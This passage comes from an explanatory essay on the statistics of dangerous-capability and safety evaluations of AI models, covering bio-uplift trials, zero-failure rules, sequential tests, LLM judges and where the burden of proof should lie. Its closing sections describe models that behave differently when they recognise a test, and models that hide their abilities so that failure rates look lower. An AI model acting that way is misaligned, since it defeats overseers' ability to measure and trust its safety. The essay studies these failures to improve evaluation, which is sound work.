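The researchers had run 50 one-sided t-tests, one for each of five measures (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty) on each of the five tasks in each of the two groups. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 92%. To prevent this, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A p-value then had to be below 0.1% to count as significant, and none was. They added in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if they had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

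The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that this footnote held the main result. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. In his view, this study had one obvious question, whether a model makes people more accurate, so it needed only one test and no correction. He called for a larger trial of experts with a single preregistered test.

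The correction made real uplift very hard to detect. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test at the 5% level has a little over a 50% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation. At the 0.1% level, the chance is below 10%. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample could detect only very large effects, and that in a test meant to give early warning, missing a real danger may be far worse than a false alarm.

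The correction was still appropriate for claims about particular tasks, such as whether GPT-4 helps experts with the third stage. An uncorrected test of total accuracy is convincing only if the researchers chose it beforehand, because otherwise they could have picked whichever of total accuracy, total completeness or the number of high scores gave the best result. But accuracy was the natural first choice, and even if experts and students were tested separately, the threshold would have been 2.5% instead of 0.1%. Marcus is right that the 50 corrected tests were a poor way to answer the study's main question.

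Some of his own arguments are weaker. He pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger people, it would probably lead on several tasks at once. He also noted that on one task, four times as many experts reached that score with GPT-4 (four out of 25) as without it (one out of 25). A one-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.17 for that difference.

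### Is significance the right criterion?

In a RAND Corporation study, 15 teams of three planned biological attacks with or without a chatbot. Neither this study nor OpenAI's found a significant difference. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) pointed out that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants.

A larger trial would be better, but it could detect even a trivial improvement, so the researchers would also need to set a margin, here the smallest uplift that would cause concern. OpenAI provisionally treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of danger, but said nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

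### The trial of 153 novices

The largest laboratory trial so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks with harmless materials that together modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks.

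Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The one-sided Fisher test gave a p-value of 0.759.

Fisher's test treats the total of nine successes as fixed. If the models made no difference, those nine people would have succeeded in either group, and random assignment alone would decide how many were in each. At least four would be in the model group 76% of the time. Hong and colleagues had registered a z-test, which relies on the normal approximation, but switched to Fisher's test because so few people succeeded. They made the switch before they knew who was in which group, so it could not have favoured either result.

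They had expected far more people to succeed, about 14 (18.8%) without models and 31 (40.4%) with them. At those rates, 75 people per group would have given 90% power. At the 6.6% success rate they saw in the internet group, they calculated only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (to about 12%) and 73% power to detect a tripling (to about 17%). With five successes in the internet group, at least 13 people with models would have had to succeed for the result to be significant.

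### What the data rule out

A p-value of 0.759 does not show that the models gave no help. The confidence intervals are more informative, but the conclusion they support depends on how the researcher measures uplift.

One way to compare the success rates is to divide one by the other, which here gives a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial was designed to detect a relative uplift of 40.4/18.8, or about 2.15. It did not rule out an uplift of that size, because 2.15 is inside the interval. It came close, since a one-sided test of the null hypothesis that the true ratio is at least 2.15 gives a p-value of 0.054.

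The other way is to subtract the success rate without the models from the rate with them. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9. Hong and colleagues calculated the interval with Newcombe's method, which combines a Wilson interval for each group and works better than the normal approximation when successes are rare. The planned gain of 21.6 points is far outside this interval. A simpler calculation confirms this. If the models had raised the success rate by 21.6 points, at least 21.6% of the people using them would be expected to succeed, and the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be less than 1 in 10,000.

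The trial therefore ruled out the planned uplift as a number of percentage points but not as a ratio. The two were the same thing in the plan, but only because the plan assumed a success rate of 18.8% without models:

| Success rate without a model | A ratio of 2.15 is a gain of | A gain of 21.6 points is a ratio of |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 points | 22.6 |
| 6.6% | 7.6 points | 4.3 |
| 18.8% | 21.6 points | 2.15 |
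| 40% | 46 points | 1.5 |

A margin therefore needs a stated scale. If the researchers had promised only to rule out "the uplift assumed in our plan", they could have picked the scale after seeing the data, and that choice would have determined whether they reported success or failure.

Hong and colleagues concluded that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. For the core sequence, that conclusion is justified if "substantially" means by 10 percentage points or more, but not if it means a doubling.

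### Ratio or percentage points?

The harm from a model depends on how many more people succeed, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the gain in percentage points. This seems to favour an absolute margin, although the gain in a trial may be very different from the gain outside it if the success rate without a model also differs. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not ask them to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would probably succeed less often.

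Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 would succeed without a model. If the ratio were 2.62, the upper end of the trial's interval for the ratio, 1,000 attempts would produce 2.6 successes instead of one. If the gain were 6.9 percentage points, the upper end of the interval for the difference, they would produce 70. The second figure is not a serious estimate, because it assumes that people with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success gain as many percentage points as people with a one-in-fifteen chance.

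A ratio is more likely than a difference in percentage points to hold in a setting where success is rarer, though it may not. When successes are rare, it is therefore better to set the margin as a ratio. The report should also give the interval in percentage points and the success rate without the model.

Someone still has to choose the margin. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. The data from the 153 novices rule out a fivefold increase in completing the core sequence. But a doubled risk of an outbreak is already a serious harm, so a margin based on this forecast should be well below five. The forecast is also only a judgement, and it concerns the uplift measured in a trial, which may differ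 from the true uplift.

### Results near the 5% line

The trial also measured success on each task separately. The table gives the results for the core sequence and four individual tasks.

| Outcome | Without models | With models | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
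| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

For cell culture, the results on the two scales are the reverse of those for the core sequence. The data rule out a ratio of 2.15, which is impossible anyway because it would put the success rate above 100%, but not a gain of 21.6 points.

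The p-value of 0.059 for cell culture is just above the threshold. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, success rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues made no correction for testing several tasks, because each task reflects a distinct skill. If the models had no effect, four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. Dropping people after random assignment can also make the groups less comparable, although almost equal numbers left each group (12 without models and 13 with them).

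An exploratory analysis of timing supports the cell-culture result. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, with a 95% interval from 1 to 11 days. Together, the two results are moderate evidence that the models helped with one task. A developer who reported only the main p-value would have left this evidence out.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, calls the results a "positive trend". The researchers tracked 22 stages across the tasks, and more people with models than without them reached 21 of those stages. This is weaker evidence than the same result from 22 independent comparisons, because anyone who reaches a late stage of a task has also reached the earlier ones, and the same people took part in every task.

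### The Bayesian estimate

Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks, including a preliminary test of basic skill. They assumed that some people are more able than others and that the effect of AI on one task is informative about its effect on the rest. For a "typical" task of this kind, they estimated that access to AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%.

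The upper limit happens to equal that of the earlier confidence interval, which was for completing the three particular tasks in the core sequence. The Bayesian interval is for a new task that nobody in the trial attempted. For completing the core sequence, the Bayesian estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

A limit on the uplift for one task does not limit the uplift for a whole project, because small advantages can multiply. In the trial's plan, models were expected to make success 1.1 times as likely on one core task and about 1.5 times as likely on each of the other two, which together gave the ratio of 2.15 for all three.

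The researchers also chose the Bayesian analysis post hoc, after seeing how few people had succeeded in the trial. Reassuringly, several versions of the statistical model gave similar pooled estimates. But the analysis supports a modest benefit better than it rules out a large one, because its upper limit depends partly on assuming that the tasks resemble each other.

### Evidence from computer-based tasks and newer models

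A test on a computer can show much more uplift than a laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology questions and exercises. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval is above 2, so these data would pass a minimum-effect test with a margin set at a doubling of accuracy. Experts using only the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with models outperformed them on three.

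The two studies do not contradict each other, because answering questions accurately is different from completing weeks of practical work, as a member of the laboratory trial's team noted in a post for METR (2026). By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether a novice could use that knowledge to get results in the laboratory.

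No published laboratory trial appears to have used 2026 models yet. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the notebooks and chat records from the 2025 trial. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen the right materials for the cloning task. Only 12 of them completed it, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. The reanalysis of the notebooks found that only 29 had used a combination of materials that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%.

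Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. The 41% is not an estimate of uplift, which would require a comparison with the internet group. But the reanalysis is a good reason not to apply the trial's upper limits to newer models.

### Designing a trial to exclude a given uplift

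A developer who wants to show that a model gives little dangerous help should make dangerous uplift the null hypothesis, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Like a non-inferiority test, this test is one-sided.

Suppose the margin is a doubling of the success rate. The null hypothesis is that people with the model are at least twice as likely to succeed as people without it. The developer can reject this hypothesis at the 5% level if the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the ratio is below 2.

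To calculate the sample size, it is easiest to work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is zero if the model has no effect and 0.693 if it doubles the success rate. With n people in each group and a success rate of p in both, the standard error of the logarithm is approximately

√(2(1 − p)/(np)).

For 80% power when the model truly has no effect, the margin must be 2.49 standard errors from zero, as in any one-sided test at the 5% level. Solving for n gives

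n = 2 × (1 − p)/p × (2.49/0.693)².

The trial's internet group had a 6.6% success rate, so (1 − p)/p is about 14.2 and n is about 365. The trial would need about 730 people, almost five times as many as took part in 2025. The expected number of successes would be about 24 in each group.

With the 18.8% that Hong and colleagues had planned for, about 110 people per group would be enough. A margin in percentage points has the opposite pattern:

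| Success rate without the model | People per group to exclude a doubling | People per group to exclude a gain of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 365 | 305 |
| 18.8% | 110 | 755 |

When successes are rare, researchers need many participants to see enough successes to estimate a ratio, but the difference in percentage points varies little from trial to trial. A trial planned around the wrong success rate can therefore be much too small, whether it measures the ratio or the difference. Researchers could protect against this by running a larger pilot, or by recruiting in waves and adjusting the final number of participants according to the overall success rate, without looking at which group the successes came from.

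These figures also assume that the model gives no help. If it actually makes success 1.42 times as likely, which is the Bayesian estimate for a typical task, the developer would need about 1,260 people per group to show that the model less than doubles the chance of success. Each participant in the 2025 trial was offered 39 four-hour sessions, so a trial of this size would be extremely expensive. Measuring a more common outcome, such as reaching an intermediate stage, would require fewer people, but the developer would have to justify treating it as a measure of danger.

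A trial meant to exclude uplift must also be run more carefully than one that looks for it. If participants drop out, ignore the model or use it badly, the two groups become more alike, which makes uplift harder to detect and a reassuring result easier to get. In 2025, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and the number of tokens (pieces of text) each person generated with the models ranged from almost none to 1.4 million. The developer should therefore train participants thoroughly, and require the upper limit to be below the margin both when the analysis includes everyone assigned to a group and when it includes only those who took part fully.

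## Showing that a harmful behaviour is rarer than a limit

The baseline in the trials of dangerous help was a group of people working without a model, but a baseline can also be a fixed limit. A developer may promise that a coding agent deletes a user's files in fewer than 1 session in 1,000, or a regulator may require that a chatbot comply with fewer than 1% of malicious requests. The null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit, and the evaluator must reject it to show that the model is safe enough.

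### The zero-failure rule

The simplest case is an evaluation in which nothing goes wrong. If the model fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model exactly at the limit p₀, this is (1 − p₀)ⁿ, and for any worse model it is smaller. A clean result therefore rejects the null at the 5% level when

(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p₀) ≈ 3/p₀.

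The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for a small limit, ln(1 − p₀) is close to −p₀.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, attributes the "rule of three" behind these figures to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Very low limits matter for widely used models. A service that receives 10 million malicious requests a year could comply with 100,000 of them at a rate of 1%, or 10 at a rate of one in a million.

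By the same rule, after n trials without a failure, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that refuses them all has an upper limit of 0.57%. That is enough to show a rate below 1% but not below 0.1%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would refuse all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

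### Allowing some failures

A test that allows no failures can easily reject a model whose true failure rate is below the limit. With a limit of 1%, a model with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The evaluator can instead run more trials and allow a few failures, using the binomial distribution to find the largest number that would still be surprisingly low if the true rate were at the limit. One failure is acceptable in 473 trials, two in 628 and five in 1,049.

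The required sample grows quickly as the observed rate approaches the limit, as *CORE-RL* (2026) notes for software agents trained by trial and error. Showing that a failure rate is below 5% at the looser 10% significance level takes 45 runs if none fail, and each failure increases the number needed.

The next table shows what more data do to the test when the limit is 1%.

| Trials | Failures allowed | Model with a 0.5% rate passes | Model with a 1.5% rate passes |
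|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% | 0.08% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% | Below 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 83 | Almost 100% | Below 0.01% |

With a larger sample, the safe model is more likely to pass the test and the unsafe one is less likely to. The test is still one-sided, so one-sidedness alone does not make a test easy for a worthless claim to pass. In Meehl's urn argument, a false theory passed about half the time because it could predict the right direction by luck. Here the evaluator claims that the failure rate itself is below 1%. If that claim is false, the chance of passing is at most 5%, however many trials the evaluator runs.

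Meehl's objection would apply only if the developer also claimed that the low rate proved a theory, for example that safety training has taught the model to understand harm.

### Stopping early

An evaluator who sees one failure in 299 trials may want to continue until the total is good enough to pass. *CORE-RL* recommends adding runs only while the early results suggest that the model can still pass. Giving up early doesn't increase the risk of wrongly passing a model, but every extra chance to pass does. If the evaluator checks after 299 trials (allowing no failures), 473 (allowing one) and 628 (allowing two), a model with a true rate of 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing at the first check, 7.6% by the second and 9.3% by the third.

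Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's 2026 ICML workshop paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, uses a sequential test to avoid this problem. After every trial, the evaluator divides the probability of the results so far at a safe rate by their probability at the limit.

With a safe rate of 0.1% and a limit of 1%, each clean trial multiplies the likelihood ratio (safe rate over limit) by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure divides it by 10. The evaluator passes the model if the ratio reaches 20 and stops without passing it if the ratio falls below, say, 0.2. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the evaluator can check after every trial.

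A model that never fails passes after 332 trials. If it fails once, it needs about 254 more clean trials to pass, but a failure in the first 77 trials ends the test. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the model passes about 89% of the time and the test takes about 360 trials on average. A test with a fixed number of trials and similar power needs 473. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% on average when the capability is absent.

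Developers often fix a failure as soon as they find it, so they worry about kinds of failure they haven't seen yet. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure, counting only the first failure of each kind against the model.

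Their method resembles a series of bets that the next session will show no new kind of failure. In the simplest version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets at odds that would be fair if the chance of a new kind of failure were 1%. Each session without one multiplies the money by 1.01, and each new kind of failure removes 99% of it. If the chance were 1% or more, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so reaching it is evidence that the chance is below 1%. Reaching $20 takes 302 sessions if no new kind of failure appears. The full method takes longer because it spreads the money over many stakes and starting times to allow for the chance of a new kind of failure falling as testing continues.

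Li and colleagues obtained tighter limits on records of real coding sessions than they did with the Good–Turing estimator, the classic method for this problem, even when they applied that estimator in only a single look at the data.

### Negative results with too few trials

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of no dangerous capability had too little power for the limits implied by the accompanying policy claims. An extreme case would be an evaluation with 100 trials and a limit of 1%. Even if the harmful behaviour never appeared, the test would not reject the null, because a model exactly at the limit would get through 100 trials without it 37% of the time.

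Testing several capabilities can require still more data. To keep the chance of any false "absent" finding below 5% across ten capabilities, an evaluator can use the Bonferroni correction and test each at 0.5%. With a limit of 1%, each capability then needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. The correction is unnecessary if the developer will release the model only when all ten tests pass, for the same reason that the two halves of TOST can each use the full 5%.

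### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, asks how much a result should change a reader's mind. The reader compares an elevated failure rate with an acceptable one that is half as high, and should multiply the odds of elevated risk by the Bayes factor for the elevated rate against the acceptable one. The table applies this to 520 prompts and a reader who starts with a 50% probability of elevated risk.

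| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | Probability of elevated risk after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.133% | 0.067% | 41% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

A clean result is strong evidence when the harm is common but almost no evidence when it is rare, because both models would then probably produce a clean result. The two results shift belief equally, in opposite directions, when the elevated rate is 0.133%. This rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so with 100,000 prompts it would be about 0.0007%.

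Kaur writes that above the crossing point a clean result "outweighs" a single failure. That is misleading when the elevated rate is 1%, because both results then favour the acceptable rate, although a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence. The elevated rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so even one failure is reassuringly few. Kaur does note that a single failure starts to favour the acceptable rate once the elevated rate is twice the crossing point.

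Kaur compared the sizes of eight evaluation suites with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a limit of 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, is too small for a limit of 0.1%.

### When another model judges the answers

Most evaluators can't afford to pay people to read 30,000 answers, so they often use another language model as a judge. A judge that misses failures makes the tested model look safer than it is. If the judge catches only half of failures and never raises a false alarm, a model with a true failure rate of 1.5% will seem to have a rate of 0.75% and will probably pass a large test with a limit of 1%.

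Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this by having people label a small sample of answers that the judge has also labelled. From these they estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of failures it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags. A limit of p₀ on the true failure rate then becomes a limit on the share of answers the judge flags:

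FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p₀.

If 1% of answers are failures, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers will flag 2.88% of all answers on average. To test against a limit of 1%, the evaluator starts from a cut-off of 2.88% and lowers it to allow for sampling error, including the uncertainty in the judge's two estimated rates. If the judge checks 10,000 answers, and its rates are estimated from another 1,000 labelled by people, of which 10 are failures, the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 2.1% of the 10,000.

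The judge's false alarms are the main problem. The judge would flag about 2% of even a perfect model's answers, so the model would pass only a little more than half the time. If people had read 299 of its answers instead, it would have been certain to pass. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that, at a true failure rate of 0.5%, using this judge is better than relying on the human labels alone only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 0.2% of acceptable answers. With a limit of 25%, as in their simulations, and a true failure rate of 15%, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers would be good enough.

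In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, the method kept the rate of false passes at about the intended 5%. Prediction-powered inference, a rival method, was usually more powerful. It uses the human labels to correct the judge's average but doesn't model the two kinds of error separately, so it gives less information about the judge's errors.

Feng and colleagues' theorem limits false passes to 5% plus error terms that disappear only as the samples grow, although they describe their error control as guaranteed for finite samples. They acknowledge that the normal approximation may be less accurate when failures are rare, which is when a cheap judge would be most useful.

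### Who should have the burden of proof?

All of these tests assume that the model is dangerous until the data show otherwise. An evaluator could start from the opposite null, that the failure rate is at or below the limit, and raise an alarm only if the data reject it. With a limit of 1%, the two approaches give these rules:

| Trials | Null of danger: the model is cleared after | Null of no danger: the evaluator raises an alarm after |
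|---|---|---|
| 100 | No possible result | 4 or more failures |
| 1,000 | 4 or fewer failures | 16 or more failures |

With 100 trials, even a model that never fails can't be cleared under the null of danger, which assumes that the failure rate is at or above the limit. Under the null of no danger, which assumes that the rate is below the limit, a model with a 3% failure rate has a 65% chance of not being flagged. With 1,000 trials, that chance falls to about 0.2%, and a model with a 0.1% failure rate is almost certain to be cleared under the null of danger. But a model that fails between 5 and 15 times in those 1,000 trials is still blocked under the null of danger and allowed through under the null of no danger.

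One reason to assume danger is that missing a real danger can be much worse than delaying a safe model. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. As *Inductive Risk* explains, Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence can never completely verify a hypothesis, so the standard of proof should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Douglas later wrote that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

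Incentives are another reason. If the null hypothesis is that the model is not dangerous, a developer who wants to release the model can make it more likely to pass by testing less.

The argument for the other null is that false alarms can be common and harmful. If the limit is one in a million, nobody can run the 3 million trials needed to pass, so every model fails and the test cannot tell good models from bad ones. False alarms also become more likely when a model has to pass many tests. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% on each of ten independent behaviours has a 74% chance of passing each 299-trial test, but only a 5% chance of passing all ten. The resulting delay can do harm, for instance by keeping a useful security tool from people who defend computer systems.

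Safeguards can have the same drawback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) while it worked to reduce its classifiers' false positives. The wider margin means that the classifiers flag some users' harmless requests.

An evaluator can set the standard of proof by how bad each kind of error would be, instead of always using 5%. In Kaur's rule, if releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release the model only when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to L. If L is 100 and the reader starts at even odds, 915 trials without the harmful behaviour are enough to favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by 100 to 1. Favouring 0.05% over 0.1% by the same odds takes 9,204 such trials.

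But a model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% would complete 915 trials without a failure only 1% of the time, so under a rule that allows no failures, the developer would almost never release it. A larger test that allows some failures would be better for both sides.

For severe, irreversible harm, the better default is a null hypothesis that the model is dangerous, and the developer should have to pay for enough trials to give a safe model a fair chance of passing. A null hypothesis that the model is not dangerous is more reasonable when the harm is minor and easy to reverse, such as a chatbot being rude, or when investigators monitoring a released model have time to follow up only a few alarms.

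### How developers worded their findings in 2026

Developers rarely publish a formal test of a dangerous capability, but their wording often implies one null hypothesis or the other. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

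This wording puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. OpenAI acted on it by pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and by monitoring the model for risky actions during training and evaluation. If the alarm had been false, the only harm would have been some delayed work. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that, after further evaluations, the company believed Astra did meet the threshold.

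"Cannot rule out" would be true even of a weak model that nobody had tested. In Astra's case, however, OpenAI had evidence of danger as well as a lack of evidence of safety, because it had seen strong results in its preliminary evaluations and consulted experts. The Critical threshold is also not defined as a failure rate, so no number of clean trials would automatically rule out that a model had reached it.

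Anthropic's wording about AI research in September was closer to testing a null hypothesis of no danger. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that its own measurements did not show that AI had lastingly doubled the speed at which it develops models. That could be true because the acceleration is well below twofold or because the measurements are too imprecise to tell. If the estimate were 1.5 times with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 2.3, the statement would be accurate, but a twofold acceleration would still be possible. To rule it out, Anthropic would need an upper limit below 2.

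In July, Anthropic made a firmer claim about Claude Opus 5, that it "does not cross our threshold for dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". The September wording is more careful because it describes the measured results, but it is a weaker assurance.

Anthropic also based its conclusion on its judgement that Opus 5.5 was far from being able to replace the company's researchers and engineers, and reported that outside testing by METR (2026) was consistent with its finding. METR used five tasks and had ten business days of access. It described its evaluation as preliminary and not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the evaluation did not provide the missing upper limit.

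For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gave a more direct reason to believe that a capability was absent. It treated Opus 5.5 as lacking the capabilities relevant to making novel weapons, and noted that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. According to Anthropic, these weaknesses limit how far the model can substitute for scarce experts. Observed weaknesses are better evidence that a capability is absent than a failure to detect it, provided that the testers tried hard to overcome those weaknesses.

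### Problems that more trials cannot fix

The zero-failure rule assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the model will receive. If 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the test, and the model fails half of them, its overall failure rate is at least 0.5%. It could still complete a million test trials without a failure.

Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the average similarity was 0.18 among prompts within the benchmarks and 0.057 between those prompts and the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks do not resemble ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, which are a small part of ordinary traffic, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

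Li and colleagues extend their method to correct for differences between the test tasks and real ones, provided the evaluator knows what those differences are. According to *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, if the model has to be safe in several settings, the number of tests needed depends on how much those settings differ.

Attackers also don't choose requests at random, and they can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit per request can therefore be far too high to protect against a determined attacker.

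Trials that depend on each other provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. If an evaluator writes ten versions of each of 30 requests and the model always treats the versions alike, 300 results without a failure provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 9.5% instead of 1%. If the correlation between versions is only 0.1, the 300 results are equivalent to roughly 158 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 1.9%.

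Sampling several responses to each prompt causes similar confusion. Kaur's example is the Claude 2 model card, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

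The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises nine out of ten tests and never fails in those. A failure rate of 1% in real use will then appear as 0.1% in the evaluation. With a limit of 1%, the model will pass a 299-trial test that allows no failures about 74% of the time, instead of the 5% expected if it behaved as it does in real use. If the test allows some failures, adding trials makes the model even more likely to pass, because the estimate gets closer to the misleading 0.1%.

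Evaluators can check whether their methods would find a dangerous capability by trying them on a model known to have it. Kaur calls this a positive control and notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without harmful behaviour to provide as much evidence that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the team instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would lower the odds only by a factor of 1.5.

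A positive control is less useful if the new model hides its abilities and the known one does not, because the test will then seem more sensitive than it is. Tests can also miss the most serious dangers because nobody has designed a way to detect them. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a case where the detection rate drops to 10% once the danger passes a certain level. Beyond that level, the estimate falls further below the true capability as the capability rises.

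*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on a model's capabilities. That is right if the limit has to cover every prompt, tool and attacker the model might encounter. But a test can establish an upper limit on how often the model fails under stated conditions, so a developer who reports one should describe how it chose the prompts, how many of the trials were independent, and how it checked whether the model was holding back.
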